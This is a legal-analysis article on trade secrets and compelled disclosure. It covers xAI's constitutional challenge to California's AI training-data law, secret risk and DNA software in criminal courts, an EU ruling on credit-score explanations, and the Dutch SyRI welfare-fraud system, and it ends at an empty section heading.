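The Supreme Court dealt with both questions in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). To get approval to sell its pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data that cost more than $23.6 million to produce. Congress later let the agency publish much of this data and use it to evaluate competitors' applications. The Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as property, and that whether the government had taken them depended on what federal law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

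| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about confidentiality | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | It promised nothing specific | No taking |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | It promised to protect data that the company marked as trade secrets | A taking, if the agency broke the promise |
| After September 30, 1978 | It told companies how the agency could use and publish the data | No taking |

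In cases like this, courts usually weigh how much money the owner loses, whether the rule upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably based an investment, and what kind of action the government has taken. These factors come from a 1978 case about the Penn Central railroad's plan to build above its New York station. In Monsanto, the company's expectations decided the outcome.

xAI discussed Monsanto in a brief it filed in a related case about drug prices. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) relies on the part of the decision about data that the government had promised to protect. But California never promised to keep xAI's training data confidential. xAI also points out that pesticide makers had valid expectations of secrecy even though they worked in a heavily regulated industry. That is true of the data from 1972 to 1978. The brief does not mention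 that Monsanto lost on its later data, when the industry was just as regulated but companies knew the government might publish.

xAI's takings claim also depends on when it collected its data. California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, so xAI knew about the law before it spent money on data for a model it trained in 2026. Its claim is stronger for data it collected in the first year or so after its founding in 2023. Monsanto lost on its oldest data partly because it had given that data to the government without a promise of secrecy, whereas xAI kept its data to itself. The law is therefore most vulnerable under the Takings Clause where it reaches back to 2022, although information about how a 2023 model was made is probably not worth much to a competitor now.

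### The cigarette recipes

The best precedent for xAI is Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand, in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if that could reduce risks to public health. Although the state had not promised confidentiality, a federal appeals court struck the law down because the companies had spent heavily on keeping their recipes secret and publication would have destroyed the recipes' value as secrets. In the lead opinion, the judge also doubted that publishing complete lists would do much for public health.

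The decision weakens one of California's arguments. According to xAI's brief, the state told the trial court that xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny". The tobacco companies could have expected more scrutiny too, and they still won. Expecting regulation in general is different from knowing about a particular rule, so California would do better to rely on the date it enacted AB 2013.

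However, the summaries that developers have posted so far are far less detailed than a cigarette recipe. A rival learns about as much from "public internet data" as it would from "tobacco and flavorings." xAI's argument from Philip Morris would be much stronger if California required developers to name every dataset and give its share of the training.

xAI also has to deal with a newer decision that binds federal judges in California. Oregon requires drug companies to explain certain large price increases to a state agency. The agency posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires it to publish them. The industry's trade association, PhRMA, argued that every such publication would be a taking. Koh (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, rejected that argument for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that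 covers California and Oregon. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed with the result on takings because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception.

PhRMA told the court that drug companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in Oregon by December 2023, and that the state had not published any of them. California's law offers no such protection, which favors xAI. But the Oregon figures show why a judge might not take a company's word for what is secret. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 claims in 1,112 reports, or more than four per report, under a law that mostly requires them to disclose prices, costs and sales.

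Even if xAI had a good takings claim, it might not get the law blocked, because the usual remedy is money. In Monsanto, the Supreme Court refused to block the pesticide law because the company could sue for payment after a taking. The Court confirmed in 2019 that judges should generally not stop a taking when the owner can get compensation later. Compensation is little help to a company whose secret is already on a public website, since nobody can be sure what the secret would have earned. xAI therefore has a reason to put more weight on its speech claim, which could stop the law.

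### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right of both people and companies not to speak. Courts judge a law that compels speech by one of three tests.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law to pass, and most laws fail it. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Intermediate scrutiny, from the 1980 Central Hudson case, requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.

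The most lenient test for disclosure rules comes from Zauderer (1985). When lawyers advertised that clients who lost would owe no fee, Ohio required the ads to add that those clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because it made the lawyers state only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services and was reasonably related to preventing deception. A rule can still fail this test if it is unjustified or too burdensome.

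The two easier tests apply to commercial speech, which in the narrowest sense means speech that proposes a sale, typically an advertisement. xAI argues that a company that has said nothing about its training data is not advertising it, so a law that makes the company speak should face strict scrutiny. California replies that the summaries state facts about a product on sale.

In the Oregon case, Koh sided with the state on a similar question, holding that the price reports were commercial speech because they gave buyers economic information about particular drugs, and that they passed intermediate scrutiny. Oregon had no data showing that its reports lowered prices, but Koh thought it was common sense that publishing them would help buyers negotiate, and helping buyers was the state's stated aim.

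### Why X Corp. won

The same appeals court had reached the opposite result a year earlier in X Corp. v. Bonta (2024). California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. Elon Musk's company X challenged the requirement, and the court applied strict scrutiny and ruled that X was likely to win.

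Although that law also required facts on its face, such as whether a company defines hate speech, the court thought companies would have to recast their policies in the state's terms and so implicitly take a position on which opinions to restrict. People debate what counts as hate speech outside commercial transactions. Koh relied on this difference to uphold the Oregon law, because the factors behind a drug's price don't express a political view.

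Most of AB 2013 looks more like the Oregon law, because it requires developers to disclose facts rather than opinions, such as the number of data points in a dataset and the date when collection began. Disclosing whether the data includes copyrighted work is more awkward, because developers are defending lawsuits over the use of such work. But whether a dataset includes copyrighted work is still a matter of fact. Those lawsuits are mainly about whether the training was legal, which AB 2013 does not require developers to address.

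xAI has a better argument about the topics that require reasons, such as why a developer cleaned its data. Judge Bea would have struck down Oregon's demand for the reasons behind a price increase on the ground that it went beyond commercial speech. If the Supreme Court came to agree, these topics would be in the most danger. The rest of the law could survive, since courts normally strike down only the invalid parts of a statute.

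AB 2013 is also more vulnerable than the Oregon law because it makes developers post the summaries on their own websites, while Oregon's agency publishes the reports itself. The Supreme Court has treated publication by the state as the lighter burden because it does not force a company to convey an unwanted message. California could easily fix this by collecting the summaries and posting them itself.

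xAI also disputes the state's reason for wanting the information. Courts have said that "consumer curiosity" alone does not justify compelled speech, and xAI argues that California offered the trial court no other justification, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). In its complaint, quoted by the National Law Review, xAI said that consumers care far more about how well a product works than about technical details of its datasets.

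xAI is probably right about someone who uses Grok to plan a holiday. A hospital choosing a model for its doctors has a practical reason to ask whether the training data contains patients' personal information, though, and a publisher might want to know whether it contains copyrighted books before building a product on it. These customers could use the answers to choose between products, which is what the state says the law is for. It is harder to think of a buyer who needs to know how many data points a dataset contains.

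### The rulings so far

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the lawsuit continued. He thought the required summaries were probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

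Courts can limit who sees the evidence when a company is reluctant to describe a secret it is suing to protect. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI's own complaint mentions cases in which judges allowed only lawyers to see AI companies' training data. xAI could have asked to show Bernal a specific secret on similar terms and explained which of the 12 topics would expose it.

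Bernal later paused the case while xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so even a clear ruling may not decide the underlying claims.

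Forrest's question is hard for California to answer. xAI suggests in its brief that, under the reasoning in the Oregon case, a state could make Hermès explain who gets to buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs publish its junior bankers' hours. Consumers might want either piece of information. Koh answered that the information must be closely tied to the sale of a product, but almost everything a manufacturer does has some connection to what it sells. Courts could reasonably require a state to show which purchasing decision each item would help with. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of its brief supporting California, accepts another limit, that a disclosure law must not unduly burden the company's speech.

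The Supreme Court may first rule on questions that could decide much of xAI's case. PhRMA has asked it to review the Oregon decision, and on June 22, 2026, the Court invited the federal government's views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, quotes an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70 to 75 percent of such cases. Morgan works for a foundation that opposes these laws and hopes the Court will reverse. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, PhRMA is asking the Court to decide whether intermediate scrutiny is the right test and whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets.

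If xAI wins on its free-speech claim, the ruling could also affect AI safety laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling would endanger other existing and future transparency laws. SB 53 might be easier to attack than AB 2013, because a risk assessment is closer to an opinion than a list of data sources is. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths and dollar losses and lets each company describe its approach in its own words, which could help defend it. A win on xAI's takings claim would probably do less damage to other laws, because it would depend on what a particular law exposed and when the company had invested.

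### One fact and three audiences

Suppose a developer discovers that its model reasons much better after training on 30 million worked exercises licensed from a small tutoring company. Its rivals don't know this, but any of them could license the same exercises.

The property claim is strongest if the state makes the developer publicly name the tutoring company whose material it licensed, especially if the developer bought the license before September 2024. A rival could then contact the company, and the secret would be lost. If the law requires only the words "licensed educational material", rivals learn much less and the claim is weak. On the speech claim, a court would probably apply one of the tests that are easier for the state to meet, because the name is a plain fact about a product. But California would still have to explain what customers could do with the name that they could not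 do with the general description.

If the developer instead reports the name to a regulator that must keep it confidential, the secret keeps its value, and there is normally no taking. There could be one if the regulator broke a promise not to publish the name or use it to help a rival, as in the middle period of Monsanto. The speech claim is also weaker, because companies routinely give facts to tax and securities officials.

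However, requiring companies to give a regulator their opinions still raises the speech problem, even if the answers are confidential. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that online businesses give California confidential reports on how their services might harm children. The court objected to making companies give their views on a controversial subject, even in private. A regulator could safely ask who supplied the exercises, but might run into the same objection if it asked whether the model is bad for society.

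Finally, an auditor bound to secrecy could read the license and confirm that the developer described its data accurately. Both constitutional objections are weakest here, because the developer would only have to open its files and only a handful of people would learn the name.

Audits can also raise constitutional problems. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land. A developer could make the same claim if the state placed an evaluator in its offices, as the proposed ASSURE Act would. The Court said that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. That should protect most audits, but it may not cover an evaluator who stays all year.

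Publishing the auditor's findings could also raise the speech objection again, especially in Illinois, where the developer itself has to post the auditor's criticism. The New York bills would be easier to defend because they leave publication to the auditor.

### Secrecy as a reward for investment

xAI openly supports its property claim with an economic argument. If rivals can see how a company trains its models, the company has less reason to look for better methods. Suppose a developer spends $30 million testing 50 datasets and finds three that help. A competitor that learns which three could license them for $5 million and skip the tests. The developer might not fund such research again if its competitors can benefit without sharing the expense.

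This is a good argument against making companies name their best datasets. In its reply brief, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. That may be true of an unusual source, but every developer already knows that the others use public web pages and synthetic data. Besides rewarding research, secrecy would also benefit a company that trained on pirated books, and the public has no reason to protect that benefit.

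Supporters of disclosure add that a company that enters a regulated market accepts its known conditions. The Supreme Court made a similar point in 1919, when it let Kansas require a syrup maker to print its ingredients on the label and held that a manufacturer has no constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers fair information about them. Monsanto lost on its later data because it had applied to sell pesticides knowing what the agency could do with its submissions.

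PhRMA (2026) warned the Supreme Court that states could use this reasoning to describe any confiscation as "a condition of market participation". The objection has some support in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), in which the government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop and argued that they could avoid this by leaving the raisin market. The Court replied that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can withhold until the owner gives up constitutional rights. It distinguished Monsanto, which concerned a license to sell dangerous chemicals.

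xAI's case falls somewhere between the raisin and pesticide cases. Nobody needs California's permission to offer a chatbot, so the state cannot say that it gave xAI a license in exchange for the summary. But AB 2013, like the Kansas syrup law, requires companies to disclose information about the product rather than give the government part of the product itself. xAI also had 15 months' notice before the law took effect. The argument from known conditions is therefore fairly strong for general facts about new models. It is weaker for old models and for details as specific as a recipe, which California could obtain through a confidential report without destroying their value.

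## Secret software in court: COMPAS, TrueAllele and Dun & Bradstreet

A defendant can examine a company's software without the public seeing it, so the takings objection that xAI raised in California is much weaker in a courtroom. Courts must also weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the defendant's right to a fair hearing, and American judges disagree about which should prevail. A Wisconsin court allowed a secret risk score to be used at sentencing, a California court protected the code behind a DNA match in a murder case, and a New Jersey court ordered the owner of that same code to show it to a defense expert. In 2025 the European Union's highest court held that people are entitled to an explanation of their credit scores that they can understand, but not necessarily to the algorithm.

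### A risk score with warnings

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he drove it only afterward. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to a charge over the stolen car. Prosecutors dropped the more serious charges, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

The judge also received Loomis's scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. It uses the person's criminal record and interview answers, and bases its estimate on how people with similar records and answers behaved, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. The judge said COMPAS had identified Loomis as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and sentenced him to six years in prison,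 ProPublica reported.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, let defendants see their answers and scores but would not reveal how the software weighed each answer. Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, because he could not challenge a calculation he could not see. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check that the answers were correct and that the sentencing judge had independent reasons for the sentence.

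The court did require anyone who gives a judge a COMPAS score to warn that the maker keeps the weights secret, that Wisconsin has not validated the tool on its own population, and that some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Judges can't use the score to determine how severe a sentence should be, and should explain what else they considered, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016).

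Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. One weakness in the ruling is that defendants can check the answers in their COMPAS reports but not how the score is calculated from them. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, found a wrong answer in his report after a parole board refused to release him, but without knowing the weights he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score.

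The warnings don't help much either. Suppose a Black defendant scores 8 out of 10. The judge reads that the tool may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants, but not by how much, so the judge can't tell whether to treat the 8 as a 7 or a 4. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result in Loomis's case but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

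It is also unclear how judges may use the score. The court said they could use it to decide whether an offender could safely live under supervision in the community, but that it must not determine whether an offender goes to prison. For many defendants, those two decisions are very close.

The best defense of the ruling is that judges without COMPAS also predict who will reoffend, and nobody can inspect how they weigh the factors. But judges have to give their reasons, and a higher court can review them. The US Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on Loomis's case and then declined to hear it (Written Description, 2017), so the question remains open in other states.

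### How software weighs a DNA mixture

COMPAS influences a sentence, whereas DNA software can supply the main evidence of guilt. When one person leaves a good sample, an analyst can compare it directly with a suspect's DNA. The mixed DNA on a gun that four people have handled is much harder to interpret. Each person has two genetic variants at each tested location, or locus, so the mixture could contain up to eight per locus. Some may be too faint to detect, and contamination can add others.

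TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, uses a statistical model to interpret such mixtures. It reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the laboratory's data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had. In simplified form, the software calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies these ratios together. If three loci give ratios of 10, 20 and 0.1, the result is 20. The third locus counts against a match because its ratio is below 1.

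Real results are far larger. In a federal case against Lafon Ellis, the company's experts said a match to DNA on a gun was 21.4 trillion times more probable than a coincidence, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). A jury that hears such a number is unlikely to acquit unless the defense can give it a reason to doubt the software.

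### California protects the code

Police arrested Martell Chubbs for the 1977 murder of Shelley H. after a laboratory matched him to old DNA evidence. TrueAllele then produced a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion. Chubbs asked for the program's source code. The trial judge ordered its maker, Cybergenetics, to provide the code and was willing to limit who could see it, but the company refused.

The California Court of Appeal (2015) overturned the order in January 2015, holding that the code was a trade secret and that Chubbs had not shown a specific enough need for it. Prosecutors had argued that disclosure would be financially devastating for the company, according to Quimbee's *People v. Chubbs*. Tashea's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* reports that Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months.

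The ruling put Chubbs in a difficult position, because he had to say what might be wrong with the code before he could look at it. Defendants can sometimes do this by pointing to an odd result or to known errors in similar programs. But the court gave little weight to the trial judge's compromise, which would have reduced the risk to the company without making Chubbs rely on its assurances. Another California appeals court ruled against disclosure in 2018, in a case about STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor.

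### New Jersey opens it

In April 2017, two Jersey City police officers saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man a few blocks away. Ordinary DNA testing showed that Pickett was the main contributor to samples from a ski mask found along his route, but the samples from a revolver were too poor to interpret. The TrueAllele software linked Pickett to the revolver as well, but did not link the other man to anything.

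No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so prosecutors had to show at a hearing that scientists in the relevant fields generally accepted it. Corey Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before questioning the company's founder, Mark Perlin. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division wrote that "hiding the source code is not the answer" and ruled that Pickett should have it under a protective order, along with records of bugs, tests and changes.

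The prosecutors had already agreed to some form of inspection, so the real dispute was over its terms.

| | Prosecutors' terms | Defense's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Taking notes | By hand only | Typed notes, analysis software and screenshots of relevant lines |
| Penalty for a leak | An automatic $1 million, even for carelessness | Civil and criminal sanctions for willful violations |
| Insurance | $3 million of coverage | None |

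TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Perlin estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish, and argued that the code would therefore be of little use. The judges concluded from the same estimate that an expert with only pen and paper could not inspect the code properly and needed to run and test it. They also noted that the model protective order of a federal court in northern California, which handles some of the world's most valuable patent disputes, includes no automatic fine and lets experts print parts of the code.

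The ruling requires a defendant to show a particular need for the code before getting it. The judge considers expert testimony, how specific the request is, and whether a protective order can protect the company. California had also required a particular need, but under this ruling Pickett could show it with an expert's detailed explanation of why such programs fail and what the expert would look for, even though the expert had found no error in TrueAllele.

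Eighteen courts had refused to order the disclosure of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges called these rulings a "house of cards" because many relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, which had relied on two studies co-written by Perlin. Later the same month, a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered the company to disclose the code to Ellis's lawyers under a protective order. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Ellis, described this as the first federal ruling on the question.

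### What inspectors found in other programs

The New Jersey judges were influenced by what had happened with the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. The office resisted disclosing the code until a federal judge ordered it to. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who later became Pickett's expert, then found a function that the published descriptions of FST did not mention and that sometimes removed a locus from the calculation without notifying the user.

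In the earlier example, removing the third locus would raise the likelihood ratio from 20 to 200 because that locus pointed away from the suspect. Removing the second would reduce the ratio to 1. A hidden rule that removes loci could therefore help or hurt a particular defendant. But two software experts, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the New Jersey court that FST's rule tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The city has since stopped using the program.

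FST had passed several validation studies, in which scientists run software on samples whose contributors they know. But the function may have been added after one of those studies, which would mean the study tested a different program from the one used in court. The same could be true of TrueAllele. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, pointed out that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study the prosecutors cited.

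The court's other example, STRmix, is weaker. It wrote that analysts had discovered coding errors in STRmix after a court forced the company to reveal its code, and that the errors affected 60 cases. But the court conceded later in the opinion that testing had first detected the errors, and cited a newspaper report that the corrected likelihood ratios appeared to be the same as the originals. STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its record. The STRmix errors are therefore better evidence for careful testing than for reading code, though FST remains a good example of a problem that testing missed.

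### The argument against a trade secret privilege

In 2018, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that owners of trade secrets should not have a privilege, or right to withhold relevant evidence, in criminal cases. Most American courts and legislatures assumed that they should. Wexler thinks the privilege has little historical basis in criminal law, harms defendants and isn't needed to protect companies.

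Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing valuable information, whereas a murder defendant's lawyers would use the code of DNA software only to defend him. Even without a trade secret privilege, the judge could punish them if they revealed the code, and could refuse requests for irrelevant material. Abolishing the privilege would therefore take away only companies' power to withhold code that a defendant needs.

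Wexler adds that trade secret privilege does more damage in criminal cases than in civil ones. Companies that sue each other can usually demand documents and question witnesses long before trial, but criminal defendants in many states have fewer ways to get information. Wexler argues, in a passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2018), that evidence rules have to account for this difference to produce consistent results. Samuelson (2017) notes in *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases* that judges created the privilege in most states and could correct it without waiting for legislators. Members of Congress have proposed the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which would write Wexler's approach into federal law.

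Another legal scholar, Natalie Ram, has argued that companies would develop enough of this technology without trade secrecy. Patents are one reason to think so. If TrueAllele's code leaked, its patent would still stop a competitor from copying the patented method, though not from learning the details that the patent leaves out.

Wexler is right that defendants are not competitors, but their experts might be. Few people can review DNA software, and Adams had examined both FST and STRmix before he asked to see TrueAllele. The defense's proposed order in Pickett dealt with the most obvious risk by excluding anyone with a commercial interest in competing software. Evasion is hardly a concern with DNA software, because nobody can change their DNA after reading the code, though it is of some concern with software that scores welfare claimants.

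### The vendors' replies

Cybergenetics argues that reading code is the wrong way to check whether software works. In the company's *Pennsylvania court ruling denies source code discovery request* (2016), Perlin said that scientists test a program by running it on real data and "do not read source code text". The company lets either side in a case run TrueAllele and publishes the mathematical method. In a presentation on the Chubbs case, Cybergenetics (2022) called the demand for code a "gambit" in which defense lawyers ask for something a company can't release, hoping the judge will exclude the DNA evidence.

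On March 26, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely accepted the argument about testing and upheld the use of TrueAllele in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*. Police had found a gun in Anderson's home in Pennsylvania, and TrueAllele calculated that a match between him and the four-person DNA mixture on it was 11.5 trillion times more probable than coincidence. Anderson's lawyers could run the software and had data from its validation studies, but they did no tests of their own. According to Perlin's article in Forensic Magazine, *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, the court refused to allow "a fishing expedition through TrueAllele's source code".

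The two courts applied different tests. Under the federal test, a judge considers whether experts can test a method, how often it makes mistakes, what standards govern it, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it. Anderson said computer scientists had not accepted TrueAllele, but the Third Circuit thought only acceptance by forensic geneticists mattered. The New Jersey judges had included computer scientists, because a programming mistake can make the software useless even if the genetic theory is sound. The New Jersey approach seems better for a program with 170,000 lines of code.

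The courts also disagreed about whether Perlin's involvement in the studies mattered. Of the seven published studies of TrueAllele before the New Jersey court, he had written six and advised on the other. The judges concluded that nobody independent had validated the program. By Anderson's appeal there were 42 studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and Perlin had co-written seven of the eight. The Third Circuit thought this mattered little because anonymous scientists had reviewed them. But journal reviewers normally read an article's account of the work without repeating the experiments or inspecting the software.

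The prosecution's strongest evidence was that Cybergenetics had run the same data through five other programs, and all of them connected Anderson to the gun. Their likelihood ratios ranged from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, a ten-billion-fold difference. Perlin attributes the higher numbers to more powerful programs, which is plausible, but the comparison supports the claim that Anderson's DNA was on the gun much better than it supports any particular figure in the trillions. The reported error rate of 1 in 146 trillion must come from a calculation, because nobody has tested trillions of people.

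Testing should usually come before code review because it takes less work, and a strange result would give a defense expert a specific reason to ask for more access. But validation studies had not revealed FST's hidden function, so if defendants had to find a fault before they could see the code, some faults that only the code reveals would stay hidden.

Companies also warn that a leak could ruin them. Perlin told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. STRmix is some evidence that a product can survive inspection, since courts have ordered disclosure of its code under protective orders and it is still in use. In March 2025, a New Jersey trial court admitted STRmix evidence after a challenge in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro*.

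A company's risk does grow with each inspection. If each review had a 1 percent chance of causing a leak, 50 reviews would have about a 40 percent chance. It would make more sense for independent experts to review each version of a program once, under a protective order, and give their findings to every defendant whose case depended on it. Defendants could then ask for further access to investigate specific questions. Sharing the findings would also help people who can't afford an expert, and people who want to use the software to prove their innocence. Perlin says his company has helped exonerate more than 15 people.

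### Facial recognition

New Jersey courts soon had to apply Pickett to software that prosecutors did not plan to use at trial. In 2019 a man robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and hit an employee with a pistol. Police used facial recognition on surveillance images to find a picture of Francisco Arteaga, which they used to identify and charge him. Arteaga asked for 13 items, including the software's name, its error rates, the original and edited photographs, the other possible matches and the source code. The New Jersey Appellate Division (2023) said he should get all of them.

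Another trial judge then ordered disclosure of the same 13 items to Tybear Miles, whom prosecutors had charged with murder. An informant who had not seen the shooting recognized a man known as "Fat Daddy" in video recorded two blocks away, and gave police his Instagram name. Police ran the profile photograph through facial recognition software. One search put Miles eighth on a list of ten possible matches. In another, the first five results were all pictures of him.

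In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously rejected a fixed list of 13 items. Prosecutors had to identify the software and explain how police had used it, but they did not have to produce the code unless Miles showed a particular need. His lawyer had told the court, "I don't know how helpful it will be in my case." Justice Fasciale, who had written *Pickett* as an appeals judge, wrote the opinion.

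*Miles* seems consistent with *Pickett*, because the two defendants needed different things. Pickett had to challenge a number that an expert would present to the jury. For Miles, the seven people ranked above him in the first search could be more useful than any code, since one of them might be the man in the photograph. His lawyers could also ask why two searches gave such different results, and whether police showed witnesses his picture because of a weak match.

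The state's association of police chiefs argued that source code should rarely be available for software that only helps an investigation. That is reasonable for the code, but police should routinely disclose the basic facts about a search, because otherwise they may have little reason to keep them. When prosecutors asked the New Jersey State Police about the search for Miles, the agency had no record of it, and the public defender's office said it was "very unclear" where the results had come from. A defendant can't ask for such records without knowing that a search took place. Public reporting on police surveillance tools, which New York City requires, may help lawyers know what to ask about.

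### An explanation instead of a formula

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a contract to a customer, known in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated CK's credit too low. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information, but the company said a trade secret excused it from disclosing more than it already had, according to Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*.

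The case reached the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* on February 27, 2025, that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company can't refuse to give an explanation because its system is complicated.

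The court suggested a company might tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. Suppose an applicant needs 600 points and gets 580. The company could say she lost 30 points because she had moved within the past year, and would otherwise have passed. If she has lived in the same flat for a decade, she knows what to correct. The company keeps the weights of the other factors secret, but she doesn't need them to challenge this decision.

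If enough people compared the explanations of their scores, they could work out part of Dun & Bradstreet's secret algorithm. If a score is the sum of 40 weighted factors and a constant, anyone who knew the data and exact scores of 41 sufficiently different people could calculate every weight. Companies can make this harder by giving only the approximate effect of each factor, as long as the explanation remains accurate enough to be useful. More complicated models would be harder both to reconstruct and to explain.

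When a company believes that an adequate explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority. That body weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest and decides how much the person may see. In CK's case, it might order Dun & Bradstreet to reveal which facts lowered the score and by roughly how much, but let the company withhold the exact weights.

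Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that the ruling stops a country from deciding the balance between secrecy and access in advance for every case, because a small risk to a company might then override a person's strong need for information. The Chubbs court also looked at an individual case, but it put the burden on Chubbs to justify access to code he had never seen. Under the European ruling, the company first has to show the secret to someone who can judge it.

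CK would have less control over the inspection than Pickett, whose own expert could look for errors that helped him. A data protection authority has to be neutral, and may lack the time and skill to examine a scoring model closely. Inspection by an authority seems a fair compromise for a phone contract, since few customers would hire a software engineer. It would be a poor substitute for a defense expert in a murder trial, and the GDPR does not cover criminal prosecutions.

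A clear explanation can also be false. The applicant who lost 30 points can't tell whether her address caused the refusal or the company picked a plausible reason afterward. A court or authority could find out by changing the address and rerunning the score, but it would need access to the working system, even if the company had never claimed secrecy.

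## Welfare-fraud scoring in the Netherlands and whether disclosure helps cheats

The Dutch government kept a fraud-detection system called SyRI secret, arguing that benefit claimants who knew what it looked for might be able to change what it found. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. Outsiders have since examined similar programs in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and France. The government was right that disclosure can help cheats when the clues a program uses are easy to fake, but welfare agencies have kept much more than those clues secret.

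### How SyRI worked

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system") linked records that public bodies already held to find people who might be breaking benefit, tax or labor rules. It got its own legal basis in 2014, but the approach was older. In a 2005 project covering 65 municipalities, officials used water companies' consumption figures to check whether people on social assistance were living as they had declared.

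Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, could ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run a SyRI project. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) lists 17 categories of data that a project could use, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions, education and benefits. The judges found it hard to think of any personal data that the list left out.

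A foundation that handles data for municipalities combined the files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and ran the risk model. The model gave points for each suspicious indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total passed a cut-off. The foundation then restored the flagged people's names and sent their records to the labor inspectorate, whose analysts decided which cases to investigate.

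The minister sent risk reports on those cases to the bodies that had asked for the project. A report could stay on a register for up to two years, and the police could request it, but nobody had to tell the person concerned that it existed.

The government launched five projects under the law, including ones in Rotterdam, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. It told the court that it had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts. The civil liberties groups that sued argued that this would reinforce the government's view of those districts, because investigators who search one neighborhood harder will find more violations there.

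### What the state kept secret

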